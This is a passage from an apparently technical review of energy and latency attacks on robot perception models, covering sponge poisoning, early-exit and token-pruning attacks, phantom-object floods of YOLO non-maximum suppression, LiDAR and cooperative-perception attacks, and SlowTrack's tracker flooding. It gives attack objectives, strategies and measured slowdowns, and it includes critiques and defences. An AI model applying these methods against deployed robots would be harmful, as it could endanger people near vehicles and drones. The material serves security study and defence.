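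The researchers measured the effect in a simulator that compares a zero-skipping chip with one that performs every multiplication. On the zero-skipping chip, the clean network used 62.7% of the energy it would have needed without skipping, so no attack could raise its energy use more than 1.59-fold. The largest increase they measured was 1.57-fold, which brought the poisoned network to 98.4%. The poisoned network was also slightly more accurate than the clean one, so a customer who tested only accuracy would have accepted it.

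SkipSponge alters a finished model, so the attacker needs no control over training. The attacker raises some of the model's biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, so that fewer results are negative when they reach ReLU. After each change, the attacker checks accuracy and energy, and undoes the change if accuracy has fallen too far or energy has not risen. The attacker needs the model file and at most 1% of the training images. In the simulator, te Lintelo and colleagues increased energy use by 1.4 to 13.1% while allowing accuracy to fall by up to five percentage points. One image classifier used 4% more energy, and its accuracy dropped from 91% to 89%. These increases are small, and an attacker who can already rewrite the robot's model could do far more harm by making it give wrong answers.

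Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the attack on real phones rather than in a simulator in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*. They ran clean and poisoned versions of MobileNetV3, a small image classifier, for long periods in flight mode with the screen dimmed. On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 processor, the clean model used 16% of the battery and the most heavily poisoned one used 21%. Average power during the main part of the run rose by about 12%, from 6.3 to 7.1 watts.

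The evidence is weaker than it appears from these figures. The poisoned model finished this part of the run about 9% sooner than the clean model, and multiplying power by time gives only about 2% more energy. With a somewhat weaker poisoning, the same calculation gives 4% less energy than for the clean model, although the reading for battery used rose from 16% to 20%. An older network, MobileNetV2, also used more of the battery when poisoned, but its measured power did not rise. Results on an older processor were inconclusive. Android gives only rough energy readings, and the phone slowed itself down to avoid overheating, which affects both power and time. The experiment makes it plausible that poisoning increases energy use on real hardware, but it shows no clear delay.

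### Spiking networks have more to lose

Spiking neural networks take a more radical approach to saving energy. Their artificial neurons send brief pulses, or spikes, and on suitable chips a neuron uses almost no energy when it isn't spiking. They work well with event cameras, which report changes in brightness at individual pixels instead of sending whole images. Engineers want to use these networks for obstacle detection and navigation on small robots and drones.

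The work in such a network grows with the number of spikes, so the network can do far more work at full activity than on ordinary inputs. Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. For each input, they calculated which events to add or remove to cause as many spikes as possible without changing the answer. The changes multiplied the number of synaptic operations, the work that spikes trigger in the neurons they reach, by 1.5 to 2.6. At least 98% of the answers stayed the same.

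Such an attack would be hard to carry out on a moving robot. The calculation took about four minutes on a data-centre GPU for a 1.45-second gesture recording, and the attacker would also have to replace the data between the sensor and the network. The researchers therefore built a universal mask, a fixed pattern of changes that works on every input. A steady light in the camera's view or altered sensor software might produce such a pattern, but the researchers tested the mask only on stored data. It raised the number of operations by a factor of 1.09 to 1.24. It also reduced accuracy by about 6 to 10 percentage points, which makes the mask easier to notice.

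Neither attack is designed to delay the answer, and most of the individually crafted inputs led to a slightly earlier decision. The researchers estimated energy use by multiplying the number of operations by a published energy value for Loihi 1, an Intel research chip. They left out the energy needed to update neurons and keep the chip switched on. By this estimate, a gesture network that runs once a second under the universal mask would use an extra 70 joules a day, which a drone drawing 200 watts uses in about a third of a second.

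### Networks that stop when they are confident

Adaptive networks reduce computation in a different way that needs no special chip. An early-exit network, for example, has small output layers partway through and stops at the first one whose prediction has high enough confidence.

Suppose a classifier has four blocks that take 5 milliseconds each, with an exit after every block, and stops once its most likely label reaches a probability of 0.9. On a clear image of a pedestrian, the first exit gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.70 and the second 0.94, so the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds. An attacker then alters the pixels slightly, and the first three exits give 0.55, 0.68 and 0.81. The network now has to run its last block, and it still correctly answers "pedestrian" but takes 20 milliseconds, twice as long as before.

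Whether this makes a robot late depends on how the designer set the time budget. Suppose 60% of ordinary images leave at the first exit, 25% at the second, 10% at the third and 5% at the last. The average image takes 8 milliseconds, and an attack that forces every image through all four blocks raises that to 20 milliseconds, 2.5 times as long. If the designer reserved 20 milliseconds for every image, the robot loses energy but meets its deadlines. If the designer reserved 12 milliseconds, because 85% of images finish within 10, the attack uses up time meant for the tracker or planner. The extra exits also need some computation, so the attacked network can be slower than one without them. Gu and colleagues note that adaptive systems under sustained attack may need nearly as much computation as the fixed model they replaced, or more.

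Hong and colleagues showed in 2021 that this works on real networks. Their attack, DeepSloth, alters an image so that no label stands out at the intermediate exits. On small-image benchmarks, it removed 90 to 100% of the benefit of early exits, by the researchers' own measure. They also produced universal alterations, each of which works on many images. Müller and Quiring mention a related attack that plants a hidden trigger during training, so that an adaptive model can behave normally in tests and use more time and energy only when the trigger appears.

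### Discarding parts of the image

Vision transformers, a widely used family of image models, cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into a token. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 196 tokens. In each layer, the model compares every token with every other, which takes 196 × 196 = 38,416 comparisons. Token pruning drops patches that seem unimportant, such as empty road or sky. If half the tokens remain, the next layer needs only 98 × 98 = 9,604 comparisons, a quarter as many. Other parts of the layer process each token separately, so their work falls only by half.

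An attacker can make the unimportant patches look important. SlowFormer (2023) does this with a small square that the attacker optimises once and can add to any image. In some cases, a square covering 8% of the image raised the computation to its maximum. SlowFormer pasted the square into digital images, so the result does not show that a sticker seen from changing angles would work. DeSparsify (2024) attacked three pruning methods in a similar way.

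Each of these attacks targets one method of saving work. *Energy-Latency Attacks* observes that attacks requiring full knowledge of the model are designed for narrow settings or particular types of model. An image that makes a pruned transformer keep all its tokens would not necessarily delay an early-exit network, and an attack on either would not add layers or tokens to a model that always processes all of them.

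### Sending uncertain inputs elsewhere

A robot can also run a small model on board and send only the difficult images to a larger model on a server. A gate decides which images to send, usually based on the small model's confidence. If an image makes the small model uncertain, the robot then has to transmit it and wait for the server to process it.

GateDrain, an attack on the gate, raised the share of offloaded inputs from 46.3% to 99.9%. Because the system already offloaded nearly half of its ordinary inputs, the attack could increase transmissions by a factor of only about 2.2. The effect on delay depends on the connection. If the small model takes 15 milliseconds and offloading adds 80, the attack raises the average response time from 52 to 95 milliseconds. The slowest responses take 95 milliseconds with or without the attack, but under attack almost every response takes that long.

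Bounded Escalation, the defence proposed against GateDrain, limits how many inputs a system can offload. This protects the server and the average delay, but makes the robot less accurate during an attack. Suppose the limit is 50 of every 100 inputs. Ordinary use offloads about 46, which fits within the limit. When an attack makes every input look difficult, the gate has to reject half of them. If it chooses at random, about 23 of the 46 inputs that needed the larger model get the small model's less reliable answer. A service with many users can give each one a separate allowance, so that an attacker uses up only their own. A robot with one camera cannot separate hostile frames from legitimate ones in this way.

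### Which robots use adaptive models

Few robot models seem to offer these savings, so an attacker has few targets. A standard YOLO detector runs all its layers on every image. Public descriptions of RT-2 and Helix mention neither early exits nor token pruning that depends on the image. A VLM that writes longer answers to some questions uses more time and energy on them, but that is because it generates more tokens, not because it loses these savings.

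Adaptive designs for robots exist in research. DeeR-VLA, presented in 2024, lets a VLA stop at an earlier layer when successive exits predict similar movements, and reported large savings in a simulated manipulation benchmark. An attacker would have to make those predictions differ, which is a different task from lowering a classifier's confidence, and DeepSloth's results do not show how hard it is. Manufacturers have a strong incentive to adopt such designs because VLAs are large and on-board computers have limited computing power. They can avoid missed deadlines by budgeting time for the network's full depth, and still use less energy on average.

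### What an energy rise costs a battery

A battery with energy $B$ lasts $B/P$ hours if the robot draws an average power $P$. If computing accounts for a share $s$ of that power and an attack multiplies the computing power by $F$, the robot loses this fraction of its running time:

$$\frac{s(F-1)}{1+s(F-1)}$$

The table applies the formula to illustrative machines. The drone draws 200 watts, of which its computer uses 10. The ground robot draws 60 watts while driving and 25 while standing still, and its computer uses 20 in both cases. The factor of 1.57 is the highest that Cinà and colleagues found in simulation, and 2.5 comes from the early-exit example.

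| Machine | Computing share | Normal running time | Time lost at 1.57× | Time lost at 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in flight | 5% | 30 min | 50 s | 2 min |
| Ground robot driving | 33% | 4 h | 38 min | 1 h 20 min |
| Ground robot standing | 80% | 9 h 36 min | 3 h | 5 h 14 min |

These figures are pessimistic because they apply the factor to the whole computer, whose memory, cameras and other programs would not all use more power when one network does. Even on these figures, an attack on a drone's neural network shortens its flight only slightly, because the motors use most of the energy. A robot that spends most of its day watching and waiting, such as a security robot or a battery-powered sensor station, would lose much more of its running time.

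An attack that slows a drone's perception can drain its battery more by prolonging the flight than by adding computation. Suppose the drone responds by flying at half speed. A ten-minute flight then takes twenty minutes and, if the motors draw about the same power, uses 67 watt-hours instead of 33. Even a tenfold increase in the computer's power draw would add only 15 watt-hours to the original flight.

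### Heat as a second route to delay

An attack that only raises energy use can still slow a robot down, because nearly all the electricity a processor uses becomes heat. At a steady load, the chip's temperature is roughly

$$T_{\text{chip}} = T_{\text{air}} + R P$$

where $P$ is the power in watts and $R$ the number of degrees that each watt adds, which depends on the cooling. Consider a sealed robot in air at 30°C, with $R$ at 2 degrees per watt. A 20-watt load brings the chip to 70°C, and a 25-watt load to 80°C. If the processor protects itself above 75°C, the extra 5 watts make it lower its clock speed, known as thermal throttling. A day that is 10 degrees hotter would do the same without an attack.

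In the phone experiment, the clean MobileNetV3 took about 19.5 seconds for each of its first ten passes through the test images. It averaged nearly 25 seconds over the remaining ninety, while power fell from 9.3 to 6.3 watts. Passes therefore took about 27% longer as the phone warmed up, even without an attack. The poisoned models did not slow down more than the clean one, so the experiment shows that throttling causes delay but not that sponge poisoning makes the delay worse.

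Unlike a slow stage, throttling lowers the clock speed and so delays every program on the processor, including those the attacker never touched. After a 27% slowdown, a pipeline that normally takes 20 milliseconds would take 25 and still meet a 33-millisecond deadline, but one that normally takes 28 would take 36 and miss it on every frame. The delay also builds up slowly and outlasts its cause, because the chip needs time to warm up and cool down. A single image that requires heavy computation has no effect on temperature, but a poisoned model, or a pattern that stays in view of a waiting robot, could keep the load high for long enough to cause throttling.

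A fixed power limit has a similar effect without the delay. Jetson boards let the manufacturer set a maximum power, and a board close to its limit lowers its clock speed when the load rises. This protects the battery from a surge in computation, but the robot takes longer to finish the extra work.

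## Phantom objects that overload a detector

Attacks on sparsity or early exits have little effect on a standard YOLO detector, but non-maximum suppression (NMS), the clean-up step after the network, is more vulnerable. NMS takes longer when it receives more boxes, and an attacker can make the network output thousands of confident boxes around nonexistent objects. Researchers call these boxes phantom objects.

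### Non-maximum suppression step by step

A YOLO detector divides the image into grids and predicts a fixed number of boxes in each cell. For an image of 640 × 640 pixels, its three grids have 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, or 8,400 in total. YOLOv5 predicts three boxes per cell, or 25,200 per image, while the newer YOLOv8 predicts one per cell, or 8,400. On an ordinary image, nearly all the boxes have confidence scores close to zero.

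The Ultralytics software, which many YOLO users run, reduces these boxes to a short list in five steps, in the order that Gu and colleagues describe:

1. It discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold, commonly 0.25. The boxes that remain are the candidates.
2. It sorts the candidates by confidence.
3. It keeps at most 30,000 of them, a limit named `max_nms`.
4. It takes the most confident candidate, compares it with the others and removes those that overlap it too much. It then repeats this with the most confident candidate left, until it has dealt with them all.
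5. It keeps at most 300 of the surviving boxes, a limit named `max_det`, and passes them on as detections.

The comparison in step 4 uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the network draws two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels around one pedestrian, the second shifted sideways by 20 pixels. They share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a common threshold of 0.45, the software removes the less confident box. If the shift were 50 pixels, the IoU would be 0.33 and the software would keep both boxes. A box can only remove boxes of its own class, so a car's box never removes the box of a pedestrian in front of it.

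Step 4 is the expensive one. If no candidate drops out early, the software compares each with every other, which for $n$ candidates takes

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. For 101 candidates that is 5,050, and for 19,000 it is about 180 million.

The limit of 30,000 candidates doesn't reduce this work, because neither YOLOv5 nor YOLOv8 outputs that many boxes at this image size. At 1,280 by 1,280 pixels, the grids would have four times as many cells and YOLOv5 would output 100,800 boxes, so the limit would apply. The remaining 30,000 candidates could still require 450 million comparisons.

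### 180 million comparisons, 26 extra milliseconds

The counts of 101 and 19,000 candidates come from the paper on Groundswell. In *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi (2026) ran the attack on digital driving images and timed three small detectors on an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU. The table gives the results for the most aggressive version of the attack. Each pair shows the value for clean images first, then the value for attacked images.

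| Detector | Candidates | NMS time (ms) | Total time (ms) | Original detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 101 / 19,000 | 1.7 / 30.7 | 15.2 / 41.4 | 18% |
| YOLOv8s | 52 / 6,400 | 1.5 / 5.2 | 12.8 / 18.2 | 21% |
| YOLOv11s | 50 / 7,500 | 1.6 / 6.4 | 15.3 / 20.9 | 9% |

On YOLOv5s, the number of possible comparisons rose about 36,000-fold, but NMS became only 18 times slower and the whole detector 2.7 times slower. Much of the gap comes from fixed costs. A GPU makes thousands of comparisons at once, and under attack this one got through about 6 billion a second. At that rate, the 5,050 comparisons for a clean image would take less than a microsecond, so nearly all of the usual 1.7 milliseconds goes to other work, such as filtering, sorting and starting programs on the GPU. Chen and colleagues describe this behaviour in *Overload* with a simple approximation:

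$$T_{\text{NMS}} \approx \begin{cases} T_{\text{base}} & \text{if } n \le N \\ \alpha n^2 & \text{if } n > N \end{cases}$$

With up to $N$ candidates, the comparisons add no noticeable time to the fixed time $T_{\text{base}}$. Beyond that, time grows with the square of the number of candidates, at a rate $\alpha$ that depends on the hardware and on how the boxes are arranged.

Amdahl's law explains the rest of the gap. NMS normally takes 11% of this detector's time, so making NMS 18 times slower should make the whole detector about 2.9 times slower. The measured factor is a little lower because the time outside NMS fell from 13.5 to 10.7 milliseconds. The network does the same work on both kinds of image, so the drop probably reflects imprecise timing.

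YOLOv5s takes 41.4 milliseconds and misses the 33-millisecond frame deadline, but the two newer detectors stay at about 20 milliseconds. A large part of the reason is that YOLOv8 outputs a third as many boxes, which cuts the maximum number of comparisons to a ninth, from 318 million to 35 million.

### What the attacker optimises

The line of attacks on NMS began with Daedalus in 2019. Its purpose was to ruin the detector's accuracy by filling the output with false boxes, and the extra computation was a side effect. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2023), in *Phantom Sponges*, made the delay the goal. They crafted a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that the attacker can add to any image. In simplified form, their method searches for the pattern that minimises

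$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max(0,\; \tau - p_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i h_i \;+\; \mu\,(1 - K)$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence of box $i$, $w_i$ and $h_i$ are its width and height, and $\tau$ is the confidence threshold of the first NMS step. $K$ measures how well the detections on the altered image match the original ones, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the second and third terms.

The first term pushes boxes over the threshold so that they become candidates. It drops to zero once a box has passed, which directs the search to boxes that have not. The second term shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less and more of them survive suppression. The third preserves the real detections so that the robot's operators take longer to notice the attack.

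*Overload* keeps only the aim of raising confidence. Chen and colleagues timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and found that adding candidates could make it up to 20 times slower, while preventing all suppression among a fixed number of candidates only about doubled its time. In the GPU software they analysed, NMS calculates the overlap of every pair before it removes any box, so even the boxes it removes add to the processing time. Their attacked images showed a similar pattern on a Jetson board, where the median processing time was 200 milliseconds when the IoU threshold was so low that only about 550 boxes survived, and 245 milliseconds when suppression was disabled and more than 24,000 survived.

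Leaving out the other terms also reduces the memory needed to prepare the attack. Tracking the overlap of every pair of boxes during the search needed more memory than a 32-gigabyte data-centre GPU has. Chen and colleagues instead added a method that divides the image into a grid and concentrates the changes on cells with few boxes. An attacker who also wants to slow the tracker still needs boxes to survive NMS, because the tracker receives only those.

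An attack that preserves the real detections causes less delay. Groundswell preserves them by leaving a horizontal band across the middle of the image unchanged, because a band covering 30% of the height contained over 71% of the objects in a large collection of driving images. The most cautious version kept 64% of the original detections but produced only 13,000 candidates, and YOLOv5s then took 24.0 milliseconds, well within the frame deadline. YOLOv5s took 24.9 milliseconds when Xia and colleagues ran Phantom Sponges with similar stealth. Groundswell did not cause more delay than Phantom Sponges, but its pattern takes about 80% less time to compute.

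In these tests, an attack on YOLOv5s made the detector miss its 33-millisecond deadline only when it also removed most of the real detections. Losing those detections is more dangerous than the delay. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels an extra 36 centimetres in the 26 milliseconds that Groundswell adds, but it may not brake at all for a pedestrian that its detector has missed.

### Overload on embedded hardware

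The delay is much longer on an embedded board. Chen and colleagues attacked the two smallest YOLOv5 models, both compiled for speed, on an NVIDIA Jetson NX. They crafted a separate alteration for each of 1,000 everyday photographs. The median time for the network and NMS together rose from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds for YOLOv5s, a factor of 13, and from 11.5 to 128.9 milliseconds for the smaller YOLOv5n, a factor of 11. For over 90% of the images, the attack on YOLOv5s produced more than 20,000 phantom objects.

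They then fed images through YOLOv5s one after another, as a robot would, and repeated the test on three larger GPUs.

| Processor | Clean images (ms) | Attacked images (ms) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson NX, embedded | 23 | 230 | 10 |
| GTX 1080 Ti, desktop | 11 | 62 | 5.6 |
| A10, data centre | 14 | 52 | 3.7 |
| A100, data centre | 16 | 54 | 3.4 |

The attack slowed the detector on the Jetson from 43.5 images a second to 4.3. Attacking only one image in four still raised the average time to 81 milliseconds per image, or about 12 images a second.

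Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, explain why the boards differ. (They are not the group that tested sponge poisoning on phones.) In the NMS software they profiled, the GPU filters, sorts and compares the boxes, but the CPU removes the duplicates, so data has to pass between the two. They model the time as

$$T_{\text{NMS}} = \alpha\,\frac{n^2}{S} + \beta\,\frac{n}{B}$$

where $S$ is the speed at which the GPU computes overlaps, $B$ is the rate at which data moves between GPU and CPU, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that an engineer finds by measurement. On the Jetson boards, which have few GPU cores, the comparisons in the first term dominate. On desktop cards the data transfer in the second term takes most of the time, so buying a faster GPU reduces the problem without removing it. An engineer can use the formula to work out how many candidates fit in the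 time left after the network has run. Wang and colleagues use that number as a target for adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacked images.

A camera at 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each image. In *Overload*, YOLOv5n on a Jetson NX took 22.6 milliseconds for an image with about 11,900 candidates and 39.8 milliseconds for one with about 16,400, so the limit is roughly between those two counts. YOLOv8 can produce at most 8,400 candidates at this image size, so it might stay on time. Chen and colleagues attacked YOLOv8s and reached 8,313 candidates on the median image, but they did not time the model.

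Images with similar candidate counts can take very different times to process. In one series of tests with YOLOv5n, an image with 21,423 candidates took 52 milliseconds and one with 21,536 took 163. A robot could therefore still miss deadlines if its candidate limit were based on an average timing.

### Patterns projected into the scene

All of these attacks change the pixels of a digital image, which a person standing in the street cannot do. *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* (Muller, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents DetStorm, an attack that works through the camera. A projector casts a pattern onto a surface in the robot's view, and the detector finds phantom objects in it. According to Gu and colleagues, DetStorm raised the number of detected objects by 506% on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. In 8.1 seconds, a warehouse robot moving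 at 1.5 metres a second would travel about 12 metres.

The 8.1 seconds is the longest delay, not a typical one. Gu and colleagues also caution that a paper may report a projector attack and timings on the target hardware without having combined them in one road experiment. When Xia and colleagues ran DetStorm digitally against YOLOv5s on their desktop GPU, the detector took 41.1 milliseconds, almost exactly as long as under Groundswell. A delay of several seconds therefore probably requires much slower hardware, slower NMS software or a backlog elsewhere in the pipeline. SlowPerception, which also uses a projector, adds work to both the tracker and NMS.

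Xia and colleagues propose two ways to deliver Groundswell physically. A transparent sticker on the camera lens requires access to the vehicle only once and then affects every frame. With a projector, the attacker must stay near the vehicle but can adjust the pattern as conditions change. The researchers tested neither method, and according to the material published with the paper, the patterns are not optimised for physical use. A real camera would capture a projected pattern from changing distances and angles and in changing light, any of which could lower the phantom objects' confidence scores below the detector's threshold.

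### Laser scanners and data from other vehicles

Like cameras, LiDAR scanners are at risk. They measure distances with laser pulses and produce a cloud of points instead of an image. Detection software typically sorts the points into small cells, processes the cells that contain points, and then removes duplicate bounding boxes. A cloud scattered over more cells can therefore take longer to process, even with the same number of points.

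This makes the attack harder to compute. A small shift in a point's position doesn't affect the amount of work until the point crosses into another cell, when the work jumps, so the attacker cannot simply calculate which small change increases the running time. SlowLiDAR, presented in 2023, replaces the abrupt steps with smooth approximations and searches for small changes to the cloud that raise the estimated running time. In the reported experiments, it noticeably slowed six common LiDAR pipelines. Those experiments altered recorded point clouds, so an attacker on the street would still need a way to make the scanner measure the altered points.

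CP-Freezer bypasses the victim's sensors and targets cooperative perception, in which vehicles exchange sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors, such as a cyclist behind a lorry. The receiving vehicle merges this data with its own before it detects objects. An attacker who takes part in the exchange can send data crafted to increase the computation needed to process the merged scene. The attacker has to prepare this data before knowing exactly what the victim's sensors will record when it arrives, and CP-Freezer finds alterations that work despite the time difference.

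The delay of over 3 seconds per frame on the real-vehicle testbed was more than 90 times the usual latency, so an ordinary frame probably took roughly 30 milliseconds. These results are easier to apply to real vehicles than those of the camera attacks because a radio message arrives as the attacker wrote it, unaffected by light or viewing angle. But the attack threatens only machines that accept such data from others, and most robots use only their own sensors. A vehicle that detects the slowdown could also switch from the shared data to its own.

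### The case against NMS attacks

The strongest criticism comes from *Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2025), which re-tests earlier attacks on NMS and concludes that in their current form they are "just fantasy". Jean-Philippe Monteuuis and Jonathan Petit also helped create DetStorm and CP-Freezer, two attacks of this kind.

Their evaluation framework, EVADE, covers the four attacks whose code was public: Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload and Beyond PhantomSponges, a 2024 refinement of Phantom Sponges. They tested these attacks on 15 YOLO models, 7 hardware platforms and 3 image collections, and varied the models' export format and numerical precision. They generated 114 sets of attacked images in total.

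The attacks did not carry over between YOLO versions and model sizes. Gu and colleagues report that the universal patterns of Phantom Sponges and its successor also failed on a different image collection, even when both collections showed road traffic. A pattern computed from one city's streets might therefore have no effect in another city.

Robots that use an unmodified public model remain vulnerable. Xia and colleagues point out that some driving software runs YOLOv5 with weights that anyone can download. The attacks still worked when the model's export format changed, and Overload also worked after the model was converted to 8-bit numbers, so compressing a public model for an embedded board may not stop it. A manufacturer that retrains the detector on its own data probably gains some protection.

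Two other approaches avoid or reduce the need for transfer. One group planted a trigger during training that slows NMS whenever it appears in an image, so the attacker does not have to guess the model. *Steal Now and Attack Later* produced phantom objects on several detectors and a commercial Google service without knowledge of the models, for less than a dollar per image. It did not report how much an attack delays a robot's own computer.

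The hardware results make the attacks look even less practical. Monteuuis and colleagues judged that an attacker could not exceed an application's time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds when NMS runs on a GPU. On a CPU, attacks on YOLOv5 could exceed a limit of 2 seconds, but those on YOLOv8 stayed below half a second because it produces fewer boxes. The researchers also tested three different kinds of defence, and each removed the four attacks' effect on the number of final detections.

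### What the re-test leaves open

Monteuuis and colleagues reached their conclusion about hardware by calculation. They timed NMS on each platform with artificial sets of boxes, then compared the results with the time budgets and with the number of boxes each model can output. These timings cover NMS on its own. On a working robot, the network, the tracker and other programs share the processor with NMS, and a hot chip may run at a lower clock speed, so an attack that stays within the budget in the calculation could exceed it in practice.

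The calculation also conflicts with a measurement by Chen and colleagues, who recorded a median of 217.8 milliseconds on a Jetson NX, more than double the lower budget. Differences in the boards or the NMS software may explain this, since the CPU can do much of the work even on a machine with a GPU. Gu and colleagues note that the original papers on these attacks did not report several settings that strongly affect the result, including the image size, the confidence threshold and the NMS software.

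Part of the disagreement is about how much delay is acceptable. Xia and colleagues call 41.4 milliseconds a threat because they adopt a limit of 30 milliseconds for automated driving. The same result is harmless by the standard of Monteuuis and colleagues. Neither limit applies to every robot. A slow delivery robot can wait 100 milliseconds, but a fast drone travels a metre in that time, and its other processing stages may already have used most of the time available. The re-test is therefore convincing evidence about slow robots but weaker evidence about fast ones.

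The evidence on defences has a different weakness, which Gu and colleagues explain. The main defence in the study was to lower `max_det`, the limit on final detections, from 300 to 10. Under attack, the number of boxes leaving NMS fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the 5 that clean images gave with the same limit. However, the software applies this limit in step 5, after it has made all the comparisons. If an attack sends 19,000 candidates into step 4, NMS takes just as long whether the software then keeps 300 boxes or 10. Because the limit holds the count to 10 or fewer, the count would look normal even if the attack still slowed NMS.

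A defence that cleans the image before the network runs could save time by reducing the number of candidates. The number of final boxes cannot show whether it did, so testing this requires counting the candidates that enter step 4 or timing that step. With a limit of ten boxes, the robot would also miss the eleventh pedestrian on a busy pavement.

The study examined only YOLO detectors and left out DetStorm because that attack's code was not public. Monteuuis and colleagues expect DetStorm to share the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges but did not test this. Their findings also provide little evidence about CP-Freezer, which enters through the radio link and targets the step that merges data from several vehicles.

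Detectors that need no NMS, such as YOLOv10, avoid this problem. When *TrackFlood* flooded them with phantom objects on a Jetson AGX Orin, their own running time changed by no more than 1%. Such detectors were still a minority when Chen and colleagues wrote *Overload*, which cites a benchmark of detectors for underwater robots in which 11 of 12 models used NMS. With or without NMS, the phantom boxes that a detector outputs go on to the tracker, and the default limit of 300 detections allows far more boxes than the handful of real objects in an ordinary scene.

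## False tracks that build up from frame to frame

Detector settings such as `max_det` limit how many boxes reach the multi-object tracker in each frame. But the tracker also keeps objects from earlier frames, including some no longer in view, so phantom objects can build up even if no single frame contains many.

### Tracking by detection

Most real-time trackers use a method called tracking by detection. A track is the record of one object, with an identity number, a position and a speed. For every new frame, the tracker works through four steps:

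1. It predicts where each track should be by now, usually with a Kalman filter, which assumes a constant speed and corrects its estimate after each new measurement.
2. It builds a cost matrix, a table with one row per track and one column per detection. Each entry measures how badly the two fit together, for example how little their boxes overlap.
3. It assigns detections to tracks so that the total cost is as low as possible, often with a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm.
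4. It updates the matched tracks, starts new tracks for unmatched detections and deletes tracks that have gone unmatched for too long.

With $M$ tracks and $N$ detections, the table has $M \times N$ entries. How long the assignment takes depends on the software, but Gu and colleagues give a common upper bound proportional to $\max(M,N)^3$. If both numbers double, the table becomes four times as large and the assignment can take up to eight times as long.

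The tracker typically keeps an unmatched track for 30 frames, or one second of video, because a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van often reappears a moment later and should keep the same identity. Many trackers also require a new object to appear in two consecutive frames before they accept it. Both rules make trackers robust to a detector's mistakes. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which an attack on the detector had to succeed more than 98% of the time to change the tracking result.

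ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, matches boxes to tracks in three rounds per frame. The first round uses confident boxes, and the second tries to match the remaining tracks to less confident ones, because a low score often means that an object is partly hidden. These weaker boxes cannot start a track, but they can extend an existing one. *TrackShield* points out that an attacker can use them to maintain phantom tracks and enlarge the second round of matching.

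### Twenty boxes a frame, 600 tracks

The tracker's pool contains all its current tracks, including the lost ones it has not yet deleted. If an attacker adds $K$ unmatched detections per frame and the tracker keeps each resulting track for $R$ frames, the pool can approach

$$M \approx K \cdot R$$

With $K = 20$ and $R = 30$, the pool holds 20 phantom tracks after the first frame, 200 after ten and 600 after thirty, when the oldest start to expire as fast as new ones arrive. In an ordinary scene with ten objects, the cost matrix has about 10 × 10 = 100 entries. Under attack it has 600 × 20 = 12,000, or 120 times as many, although the detector outputs only twice as many boxes. The upper bound for the assignment rises from 1,000 to 216 million steps, but software that takes advantage of the matrix's long, narrow shape needs far fewer.

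The matrix has about $K^2R$ entries, so a tighter limit on detections reduces the work. At the default of 300 boxes per frame, the pool could reach 9,000 tracks. The limit of 10 that Monteuuis and colleagues tested would lower this to 300 tracks, which is still many times the number of objects in most scenes.

One attacked frame does little harm, because the pool of false tracks takes about a second to fill. It also takes about a second to empty after the attack stops, so the robot stays slow for a while even though its camera images are clean.

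### SlowTrack

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits this memory. The attack divides the image into strips and fills one strip at a time with phantom objects. Boxes in a new strip are too far from the existing tracks to match them, so the tracker starts new tracks. If the tracker requires two consecutive sightings, the attacker shows each group of phantoms for two frames before moving to the next strip.

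To keep a track alive, the attacker then has to get it matched again before the 30 frames run out, so each strip has to reappear in only about one frame in 30. The other strips can appear in the remaining frames, so the pool can approach $K \cdot R$ without any frame exceeding the limit on boxes.

SlowTrack creates the pixel changes by minimising a sum of three terms. The first two raise the confidence of the boxes and shrink the boxes so that more survive NMS, much as in Phantom Sponges. The third makes the features of each returning group of phantoms similar to those of its lost tracks, so that the tracker matches them again. In a test with SORT, a classic tracker that relies on predicted motion, total latency rose 51-fold with all three terms and 38-fold without the third.

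SlowTrack's average slowdowns, 453.8-fold for tracking and 28.4-fold for the whole pipeline, imply the 6% share for tracking calculated earlier only if the attack barely slowed anything else. (Both figures are increases over the ordinary time, so a 28.4-fold increase means 29.4 times as long.)

These averages cover 24 combinations of four pipelines, two video collections and three desktop GPUs. The tracking stage's slowdown ranged from 52-fold to 2,648-fold, with a median of about 236-fold. Three very high values, all from one pipeline on one collection, raise the average. Dividing the pipeline's slowdown by the tracker's for each combination puts tracking's normal share of the running time between about 2% and 44%. A robot's designer would have to measure this share on the actual machine.

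Ma and colleagues also tested how the delay affects a car. They modelled the latency under attack and added it to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator. The two scenarios were another vehicle changing lanes and a junction with a stop sign. The car crashed in 95% of runs with SlowTrack's delays and never without an attack. Two earlier attacks, Phantom Sponges and Overload, caused crashes in 20% and 41% of runs, which the paper averages to around 30%.

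The results with SORT suggest how much delay it takes to make the car crash. On one of the desktop GPUs, Phantom Sponges produced a latency of about 0.2 seconds, and the car crashed in 10 to 20% of runs. Overload produced about 0.4 seconds and crashes in 30 to 40% of runs, and SlowTrack produced about 1.1 seconds and crashes in 90 to 100%. Each percentage comes from only ten runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

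The researchers added a delay instead of feeding attacked images to the car, so these crashes are evidence that late perception can cause collisions without false detections. The simulated car with a three-second delay had combined the effects of delay and false detections. Testing the delay alone is less realistic, though, since a car that detects hundreds of phantom objects might brake long before it hits anything.

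### The same attack on an embedded board

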